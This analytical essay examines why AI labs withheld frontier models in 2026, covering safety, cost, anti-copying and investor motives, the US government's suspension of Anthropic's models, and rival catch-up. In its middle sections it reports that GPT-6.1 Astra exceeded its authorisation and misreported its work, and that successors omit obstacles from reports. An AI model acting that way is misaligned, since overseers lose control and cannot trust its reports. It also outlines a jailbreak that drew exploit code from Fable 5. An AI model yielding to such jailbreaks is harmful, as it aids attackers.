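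GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released twelve weeks apart, differ by 2.4 points on Epoch AI's index. Few people would notice that gap in everyday use, and it is well within the uncertainty of a single model's score. A ten-point gap is slightly larger than the one between GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, so it represents about eight months of progress.

The calculation is illustrative and assumes steady progress. Real progress comes in jumps, so a delay of a given length does not always equal the same number of points. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and by 8 points. At a steady 14 points a year, four months of progress would be less than 5 points.

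If progress speeds up, the same delay leaves the public further behind. If the delay lengthens as well, the two effects multiply.

| Pace of progress | 63-day delay | 126-day delay | 264-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 2.4 points | 4.8 points | 10.1 points |
| 28 points a year | 4.8 points | 9.7 points | 20.3 points |

Doubling both the pace and the 63-day delay quadruples the gap to 9.7 points. The two could well rise together, because faster research raises the pace and safety work that can't keep up lengthens the delay. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that using AI in its own research may make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safety work, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, a news report on the filing.

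The gap can grow without limit even if every model is eventually released. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months and eventually releases each one, but holds the first for 63 days and each later one 30 days longer than the one before. The ninth model, finished two years after the first, waits 303 days. By the day of its release, the company is 11.6 points ahead of the public, even at the slower pace. Whether the public falls further behind therefore depends on how the delays change from one model to the next, which a list of models that eventually came out doesn't show.

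The result also depends on when the delay starts. The 63 days run from Anthropic's announcement, but its staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview widely since 24 February, 105 days before Fable 5. The delay corresponds to about 4 points if counted from that date.

A company can also delay training a model instead of withholding a finished one. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, The Indian Express reported. Such a delay does not widen the gap, because the company doesn't have the model either.

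An index of general ability can hide a large change in one skill. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 61 days after it released Opus 4.6, and at the steady pace the index would rise just over 2 points in that period. In that time, Anthropic's best model went from almost never exploiting software flaws in tests to doing so routinely. Even a short delay can therefore matter a great deal to people who must defend against a new skill, although ordinary users lose little from it.

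### Whether a successor counts as the release

GPT-6.1 Astra is an obvious problem for the view that withholding only delays release, because OpenAI cancelled it outright. Defenders of the view can reply that customers got GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, so for them the cancellation amounted to a delay. Observers were expecting the new model before it launched. Mowshowitz, for example, thought Anthropic's Opus 5.5 would be the best model on offer at least until "6.2 Astra and Sol" appeared.

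Someone concerned with safety would judge the successor differently. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it exceeded its authorisation and misreported its work. If a carmaker scraps a design with faulty brakes and sells a sound one the next year, its customers have waited, but the faulty car never reached the road. Likewise, OpenAI permanently withheld what it had judged unsafe to the extent that it removed the faults from GPT-6.2. But the new models tend to omit obstacles from their reports, which suggests that some of the faults remain and that OpenAI released part of the problem after a delay.

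If every successor also counts as a release, no cancellation could count against the view that withholding only delays release. Some later model will outdo any shelved model as long as progress continues. For example, if OpenAI had never published GPT-2, one could have called GPT-3 its release, even though outsiders would have received neither model's weights. A fairer test is whether the public can do with the successor what it could have done with the withheld model, and how long it had to wait.

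By that test, Fable 5 counts as the release of Mythos Preview for programming and office work. GPT-6.2 Astra probably also counts as the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for most professional tasks, though OpenAI has not published the scores that would confirm it. Neither case shows that labs eventually release everything they withhold. Fable 5 still lacks most of Mythos Preview's usefulness for hacking, and Anthropic has set no date for restoring it.

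One could call this a longer delay, since Anthropic has loosened the public filters twice. Commercial pressure may have contributed. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) observed that Anthropic advertised fewer interventions in early September, when it could have published its prospectus within a week. OpenAI, at an earlier stage of its own IPO preparations, warned that Astra's safeguards might stop legitimate work. This comparison covers only two companies at one moment, but the difference is what one would expect if the need to please investors and customers weakens restrictions.

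OpenAI's later decision fits the delay explanation less well, because it took away some help the public already had, which a pure delay would not do. OpenAI tightened its cyber limits in November because GPT-6.2 Astra was better at attacking software than its predecessor. If companies keep adjusting their filters to each model's skill, the public could go without the strongest hacking help indefinitely, even if every flagship goes on sale. The wait for Mythos Preview's hacking skills will equal GPT-2's 264 days on 27 December, unless Anthropic lifts its block first.

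## The case that commercial motives explain withholding

People who expect withholding to last and people who expect only delays mostly accept that companies withhold models for safety. Sceptics argue that Anthropic also had business reasons to keep Mythos Preview from the public. They claim that calling a model dangerous advertises it, that Mythos Preview cost too much to serve to everyone, that withholding a model stops competitors from copying it, and that scarcity supports high prices and makes a company look more valuable to investors.

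Any of these could be true without the others. A business benefit does not prove a motive, since a company can gain from a decision it made for another reason. We can test each claim by checking whether it predicts something that the safety explanation does not.

### Danger as advertising

Critics suspected AI companies of commercial motives before Mythos Preview. 404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke* notes that many critics of the industry shared the view of David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, that Anthropic's warnings were self-serving. These critics think talk of danger makes a company seem more valuable and powerful. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called the routine "scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, and pointed out that Amodei and Clark, now at Anthropic, helped write OpenAI's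 GPT-2 announcement.

Some security experts were also unimpressed. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else" in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. He said a large fraction of cybersecurity professors saw the model as roughly what they had expected. According to AI Directory, Schneier told the Financial Times that the warning could have come months earlier or later, although the broader risk from AI-assisted hacking was real.

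If Anthropic had restricted the model mainly for publicity, we would expect its claims to look weaker when outsiders tested them, and we would expect Anthropic to make testing difficult. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI and now leads AI science at the AI Now Institute, complained that it had made testing difficult. In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she said Anthropic had given no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools, and that the restriction kept experts from checking its claims. Anthropic partly answered her in May by publishing figures on how many of Claude's findings reviewers had rejected.

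Other sceptics tried to reproduce the results, and AISLE, an AI security firm, reported that small models anyone can download could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, explained that AISLE's researchers gave the models only the pieces of code they already knew contained the flaws. Mythos Preview had apparently searched whole programs. Spencer Whitman of Gray Swan, another security firm, told Nolan that the hard part was finding a weak point among millions of lines of code and proving that it can be exploited.

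Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the most thorough check, combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Several of the comparisons that some sceptics used to argue that the two models were equally good relied on an early version of Mythos Preview or on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

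Those benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic was also giving its partners free credits to search with, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that it outdid the earlier tools.

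Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws therefore held up, but its claim about finding them was only partly supported. Willison (2026) had reached a similar view on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he expected the caution was warranted. He looked up the OpenBSD fix in the system's public code history and confirmed that the surrounding code was about 27 years old.

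Willison also quoted maintainers who had seen AI-written bug reports improve. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said projects used to get obviously wrong reports, but about a month earlier "the world switched" and they started getting real ones. Stenberg was spending hours a day on reports, many of them very good. These accounts are good evidence that the danger was real. But both men were describing the weeks before the announcement, when nearly everyone outside Anthropic had only public models. Those models therefore already posed some of the danger, which weakens the case for withholding one more.

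Warnings can also put people off. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that labs understate risks, relative to what they believe, more often than they overstate them. In August, Amodei said some people had urged Anthropic to run a marketing campaign with a positive spin (quoted in Willison, 2026). They would have been unlikely to do so if warnings were winning over the public. But companies with software to protect are a different audience, and Anthropic had a new product to sell them. Its post on expanding Glasswing mentioned Claude Security, which scans code with the company's public models.

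Publicity may explain the dramatic tone of the April announcement, but it doesn't explain the restriction well, because a company that releases the best model on the market also gets attention. It explains OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra even less well, because it was poor publicity for OpenAI to say publicly that its new model exceeded its instructions and misreported its work.

### The cost of serving the model

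The argument about cost has better evidence. In Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson explained it through opportunity cost. A chip serving one customer cannot serve another, and Anthropic already had too few chips for its existing models. Customers were complaining that Claude had become worse. Offering a much larger model to flat-fee subscribers would have worsened the shortage.

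If cost was a real reason for withholding the model, one would expect Anthropic to have worried about cost before the announcement, and to have released the model once it was cheaper to run or more chips arrived. Both the early concern and the later release happened, at least roughly.

On 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft announcement in which Anthropic gave two reasons for a slow rollout: the model's hacking skills and the expense of running it. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos* quotes Anthropic as calling the model "very expensive for us to serve". Anthropic wrote that it was trying to make the model much more efficient before any general release. Two weeks later, it attributed its release decision "largely" to the hacking skills.

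Amodei later confirmed that computing capacity was short. In a Bloomberg interview transcribed as *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but its revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, a pace of about eightyfold a year. He thought more capacity was available to buy but "might just take a month or two". The White House also cited computing capacity, along with security, when it objected to Anthropic's plan to raise the number of organisations with access to Mythos from 50 to about 120, according to AllMind AI's *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

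Prices also fit the argument. The last column below gives the cost of a job in which the model reads a million tokens and writes 200,000.

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, for partners after their credits | $25 | $125 | $50 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June | $10 | $50 | $20 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 | $10 |

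The price of a Mythos-class model fell by 60% in nine weeks, although the new version was slightly stronger. Anthropic may have made the model cheaper to run, as it had said it would, accepted a smaller profit, or both. It has not published what the model costs to run, so neither explanation can be confirmed. Fable 5 was still Anthropic's most expensive general release, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the company's reply that a better model can cost less per finished task.

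The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes a theory that large new computing deals made the June release possible. But Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards. Both explanations could be true, and the public record does not show whether Anthropic had been waiting for computing capacity or for confidence in its safeguards.

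However, cost cannot explain the form the restriction took. A company that is short of chips can charge a high price or limit how much each customer uses. It does not need to confine its partners to security work, since a million tokens of legal analysis take about as much computing as a million tokens of bug-hunting. A chip shortage also does not explain why Fable 5.2 still blocks most hacking requests while answering other programming questions. Anthropic had also wanted to more than double the number of partners while computing was scarce. Cost probably explains some of the 63-day delay, but not the tiers that followed.

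### Keeping competitors from copying the model

A competitor that wants to distil a model needs many of its answers. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A competitor could not do this with Mythos Preview, because only about fifty vetted organisations use it.

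*Release tension*, an article on the spread of staggered releases, puts protection against copying first among their benefits to labs. Thompson thought this protection mattered more than competition between American labs, because cheap copies threaten the prices all those labs can charge. A business that can run a free model of nearly the same quality only needs to rent chips, so it stops paying for Claude and competes with Anthropic for those chips.

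If Anthropic had this motive, we would expect it to protect the model against copying even after release, and it did. Fable 5 has filters against distillation. At launch, Anthropic also deliberately made the model's answers worse, without telling users, when they asked for help building advanced AI. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, called this "shockingly hostile" in a comment quoted in *Behold Mythos!* Anthropic soon changed the restriction so that users would know when the model refused a question or passed it to a weaker one. *Behold Mythos!* still objected, comparing the policy to Microsoft forbidding developers to write competing software on Windows.

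This motive is hard to separate from safety. A distilled copy may have the original's dangerous skills without its filters, so a developer worried about misuse would also try to prevent copying. Anthropic's safety policy covers models that can automate AI research, which gives it a reason other than profit to limit help with that work. Anthropic had also cut off access in China, which Amodei said had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue, a significant share of its income at the time.

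Anthropic's decision to sell Fable 5 to everyone is evidence against fear of copying as the main reason for withholding. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5. A company that cared most about copying would have kept its best weights behind contracts with large customers and given the public an older model. The filters can stop requests that look like distillation, but a competitor can also learn from answers to ordinary programming questions spread over thousands of accounts. The restriction protected Anthropic from copying for about two months, and the filters have protected it less well since.

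### Scarcity, high prices and investors

Thompson also argued that Anthropic needed to stay able to charge high prices because more computing would be expensive. Other sceptics go further and suspect that companies make models scarce to raise prices and impress investors. If so, we would expect Anthropic to have charged extra for restricted access and to have widened it slowly.

Anthropic's partners paid nothing until they had used up their credits, which were worth up to $100 million, or about 0.6% of the company's revenue in the first half of the year. After that they faced a high price, but only until June. Mythos 5, which only vetted users can get, costs the same as Fable 5. If Anthropic were limiting access to make more money from scarcity, it would charge more for Mythos 5.

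The effect on investors is harder to isolate. Anthropic was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion while Mythos Preview was restricted, and the stock market valued it at nearly twice as much in November, five months after Fable 5 went on sale. The comparison shows that investors would value the company highly without its best model being scarce, but it does not show that wider access raised the company's value, because revenue also grew enormously in between.

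Developers also have a financial reason to release frontier models widely and quickly. In June, when the government was limiting access to new models, Willison (2026) quoted Ball's explanation that developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Each week of delay shortens that period. Ball added that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved companies. Amodei said in his June interview that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially. He had an interest in saying so, but Ball's reasoning makes the claim plausible. OpenAI accepted a similar loss when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and launched its next flagship later than planned.

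A company that is ahead may lose little by withholding a model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* observes that Anthropic had little to lose as long as its model outperformed those of its top competitors, since it could create a buzz while preparing to deploy the model. Having little to lose by waiting is different from profiting by keeping customers out.

### How long a mixed motive lasts

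Thompson named several commercial reasons for the restriction but also supported using Mythos Preview to fix software before attackers could exploit it. After trying Fable 5, he wrote in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that he could accept that the cautious rollout had been justified. Most of the evidence fits a mixture of commercial and security motives, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done with only one of them.

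If Anthropic was willing to withhold Mythos Preview only because it could not have served everyone, it might release an equally dangerous model as soon as it has the capacity, because waiting would then lose it sales. If it would have withheld the model for safety even with plenty of chips, new data centres will not change how it treats the next dangerous one. Anthropic would have behaved the same way in April 2026 in either case.

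Capacity is already changing, and newer chips might cut the cost of running Mythos to about twice that of Opus 4 by the end of 2026, according to a hardware estimate on the LessWrong copy of *Claude Mythos #3*. The same estimate implies that developers may not be able to serve much larger models as efficiently until 2028 or 2029. Cost could therefore stop being a reason to withhold this generation of models but become one again for the next.

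Labs' fear of being copied could outlast their safety reason for withholding models. Even if defenders repaired most vulnerable software and Anthropic no longer needed its hacking filters, the company would still not want competitors to train on its models' answers. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects limited computing power, security concerns (including distillation) and government involvement to reinforce one another and keep restricting access to frontier AI. If he is right, access could stay restricted for years even as individual reasons come and go.

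GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest of the year's cases to explain commercially, because OpenAI had set a launch date, Anthropic had just released a strong competing model, and the announcement drew attention to a failure. But OpenAI still had a business reason to withhold it, since companies that let a model work unsupervised on their systems may stop buying from a developer whose model oversteps its permissions and misreports what it did.

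## The case that restricted access concentrates power

A company that keeps its best model for selected users decides which firms, governments and scientists get the strongest tools. Some critics think this is harmful whether the company's motive is caution or profit. Tanya Verma makes this argument in *The Closing of the Frontier*. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, sets it out at length. In June 2026 the US government began making such decisions too. It forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, and two weeks later it had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to customers officials had cleared.

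### Who falls behind

The Stimson Center argues that restrictions leave control over AI with a few companies and US agencies, which reduces competition and gives users little say. The harm to small firms is clearest in computer security. While Anthropic's Glasswing partners searched their software for flaws with Mythos Preview, smaller competitors had to use weaker models and could lose customers to partners that found more.

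Closed models pose a further problem for poorer countries because they often cost more than open ones and are harder to adapt to local needs. Countries that use them also depend on a supplier whose government can cut off their access. The Stimson Center thinks some countries may turn to Chinese models because of that risk.

On the day OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, Alberto wrote in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge that AI had stepped into "undemocratic terrain" (*The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*). He argued that the public loses normal access whether officials really fear these models or want a monopoly on them. He expected people to keep models of the Opus 4 and GPT-5 generations but doubted they would get much beyond those. So far he has been wrong about access, since the public got GPT-5.6 within 13 days of the preview and has had stronger models since. His complaint about who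 decides has held up better, because OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public only after officials had tested it.

### What scientists lose

To reproduce a result about a model, a second team has to repeat the experiment on the same model. The team can keep its own copy indefinitely if the weights are open, but otherwise it depends on the developer to keep offering that version on terms the team can meet. The Stimson Center lists reproducibility as a benefit of openness, along with allowing many outside programmers to look for faults.

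Fable 5's first month shows how little control a researcher has over a closed model. In the two days before Anthropic made its limits on AI-development questions visible, a researcher could have mistaken their effects for the model's real ability. From 12 June, outsiders could not repeat any test. The model came back on 1 July with a new filter that blocked harmless programming requests more often, so the same test could give a different result even if the weights had not changed.

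Giving vetted researchers access solves only part of the problem. A scientist whom the company approves can study the model, but most readers of the resulting paper cannot check its findings, and a scientist who wants to keep that access has a reason not to offend the company. Outside scrutiny continued in 2026, when the UK's AISI tested both Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, but it was limited to the few bodies that companies let in. Private weights had long kept scientists from fully reproducing results even on models that anyone could pay to use, so withholding is not the main cause of the problem.

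### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for companies to show powerful new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

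At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order covered people abroad, foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night but kept its other models on sale.

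Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he gave no supporting facts. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found the jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

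David Sacks, the former White House adviser, and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that the government acted only after Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tested the claim on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

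Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in that result. But if the results are accurate, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing that other public models didn't already offer. The government's better argument is that three days after launch, a filter had failed to block something Anthropic meant it to block, and nobody could know what else would get through.

### Whether using a model is an export

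Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

As legal grounds, he cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a rule against letting goods or technology reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

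Both grounds require an export, and it is doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. A foreign user types a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

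Commerce could reply that giving access to a model is equivalent to handing over the technology, since users might distill it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Export rules on releasing technology to foreigners exempt a program's machine-readable form, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the original code.

Rozenshtein was more generous to the government and considered its authority plausible, since some of a model's answers might count as controlled information. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking skills gave the fear of foreign military intelligence a factual basis. But it found no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreigner in the world, and warned that the same reasoning could extend to any company that sells AI-based cloud services to foreigners.

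On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Four members of the House had already sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same ability, what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide.

### How access came back

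The government restored access in steps, and it began to control access to GPT-5.6 before it had finished.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Everyone | Vetted users | Not yet announced |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet announced |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US institutions | About 20 organisations |
| 1 July | Everyone | A set of US organisations | Preview partners |
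| 9 July | Everyone | A set of US organisations | Everyone |

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to companies and agencies he listed in an annex, and to their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials had also worried about an earlier Mythos partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecom company. So the government was judging both Anthropic's filters and its choice of partners.

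Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, 9to5Mac reported, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. It also promised officials early access to important new models and significant computing power for their tests. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time.

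Customers had been without Fable 5 for 19 days. After access returned, the risk that the government could switch the models off again remained a concern for Anthropic's plans to sell shares (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The critics' argument about power depends more on this continuing risk than on the 19-day loss of access.

### GPT-5.6

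The White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

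OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with about 20 organisations. It did not name them or say what kinds they were, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* noted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. In practice, OpenAI sent names to officials, who gave feedback.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the arrangement but wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. But OpenAI also gave its own reasons for a phased release. Sol, the flagship of the series, had not reached the Critical level in OpenAI's tests, but the company thought tests could not cover every way people might use the model.

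The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer its questions. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Altman called the talks a "collaborative back and forth" and said OpenAI had made many changes during them. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

Officials contradicted one another about whether they were approving models. Lutnick wrote on 30 June that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. A week later a White House official denied that OpenAI had received any approval, saying "No such permission is required or granted" in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The executive order did not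 require permission, but OpenAI had just watched the government shut down its main competitor's best models and could hardly treat a request as optional.

The government could also face a conflict of interest. On the day of the public release, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake in the company, Quartz (2026) reported. If the government took a stake, it could hold back the products of both a company it partly owned and that company's competitors.

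### How critics and defenders reacted

People who usually disagree about AI regulation objected to the Anthropic order. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that export controls work only where goods pass through physical chokepoints. Gary Marcus, who had complained for years that the government regulated AI too little, wrote "this is not the way" in *US Commerce Department effectively shuts down Anthropic’s latest models*.

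Critics complained most often about the lack of rules. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) quoted Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said this informal system had "no consistent rules". A company kept off the market cannot show that officials treated it unfairly if there are no published criteria and no way to appeal.

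Anthropic had reason to suspect unfairness. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order. But the government's request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about the models' abilities and were not simply punishing Anthropic. It is harder to explain why the government gave Anthropic a legal order with penalties but negotiated with OpenAI. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI had been talking to officials about its release since before the order.

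Defenders of government involvement thought it was necessary but wanted it done better. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, called the government's role "super important", provided it balanced safety against broad access. A Commerce spokesman told Semafor that the department had dealt with its concerns about Anthropic in just two weeks. Sacks defended the order against Anthropic but warned after the OpenAI request that any departure from the country's pro-innovation strategy was "at our peril".

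### Three replies to the argument

Governments already restrict many dangerous goods. American laboratories, for example, must register with the government before keeping certain dangerous germs, and few people think this gives registered laboratories too much power. But the government publishes the list of germs and the conditions, and a laboratory can appeal if officials turn it down. Outsiders had no such list or conditions for GPT-5.6. The comparison therefore supports vetting in general but does little to justify how officials did it in June. It also fits filters better than withholding a whole model, since most uses of a general-purpose model are harmless.

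Another reply is that defenders need time to fix their software. The Stimson Center grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind. The June order is harder to defend this way because it took Mythos 5 away from defenders too. Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026) and Dawn reported that more than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it hampered their efforts to stop attacks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that allied countries' cyber capabilities also suffered.

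Unrestricted release also shifts power. If everyone gets a model that can exploit software flaws, attackers can use it the same day, while a hospital has to wait for someone to write a patch and then install it. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported are still unpatched, so attackers would probably gain more at first. This is a strong reason to limit hacking help for as long as attackers cannot get a similar model elsewhere, but it doesn't justify letting a company or an official choose the exceptions in private.

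### Proposals for fairer access

Publishing criteria would be the easiest reform. Mayer Brown suggests Commerce could publish technical thresholds for the models that concern it, so every developer would know in advance whether its models met them. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account of the tests, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, warned in Axios that labs could game any benchmark the government adopted. Companies could also publish the conditions for joining their vetted programmes, which would help small firms more than a rule about jailbreaks would.

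A right of appeal would force whoever refuses access to give reasons. It would do little in a case like GPT-5.6, whose preview lasted 13 days, because few appeals finish that quickly. It would matter more to a security researcher or biologist who is refused the fuller version of a company's model, since those restrictions have lasted months.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral board, which would free researchers who test models early from depending on the developer's goodwill. But other teams could reproduce their results only if developers also kept old versions available with the same filters.

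Licensing by a public body would change the most. In an essay that June, Amodei proposed letting the government block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protections against favouritism. On the night of the suspension, Anthropic again asked for a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set the standards. A licensing law would bind officials as well as companies, and courts could enforce it. But it would leave the power to block models with the government, which is what Alberto fears. A long application would also be harder for a small company to manage than for a large one.

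The Stimson Center would rather reduce the need for restrictions by spending on faster patching and stronger defences. These would help against any attacker, whichever model they used, and would not require anyone to choose who gets access. But they would take years and public money, and the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

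## Whether rivals and open-weight models cancel the effect of withholding

Withholding a dangerous model protects people only while attackers cannot get the same ability elsewhere. If a competitor sells a similar model within weeks, or publishes the weights of one within months, the developer has given up sales and delayed attackers only briefly. So how long labs can keep withholding models depends partly on how quickly others catch up.

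### GPT-5.5 and the simulated network attack

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by the British institute AISI, reported that GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview had completed it the same number of times in April. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

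OpenAI could not have copied Mythos Preview in 16 days, so it must have already been building GPT-5.5. The two companies had reached a similar level of capability at about the same time, and Anthropic could not have prevented that by anything it did with its own model.

The two models may not have been equally good, despite their equal scores. AISI later tested a version of Mythos Preview from a later point in its development. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. With so few runs, the difference between three successes and six on The Last Ones could be chance, but the success on the second attack is harder to attribute to chance. Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks also put Mythos Preview further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5. Neither model faced any defenders in AISI's tests, which began with the attacker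 already inside the network.

AISI measured what GPT-5.5 can do, but customers use the public version through OpenAI's safeguards, which may block an attack that the model could carry out. So the release shows that Anthropic could not keep this level of skill off the market by itself, but not that every attacker could use it from 23 April. An attacker who could not get into Anthropic's partner programme could try to get past OpenAI's safeguards instead, so once two companies have a dangerous skill, the public's safety depends on the weaker company's restrictions.

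### Attempts to match Mythos with other models

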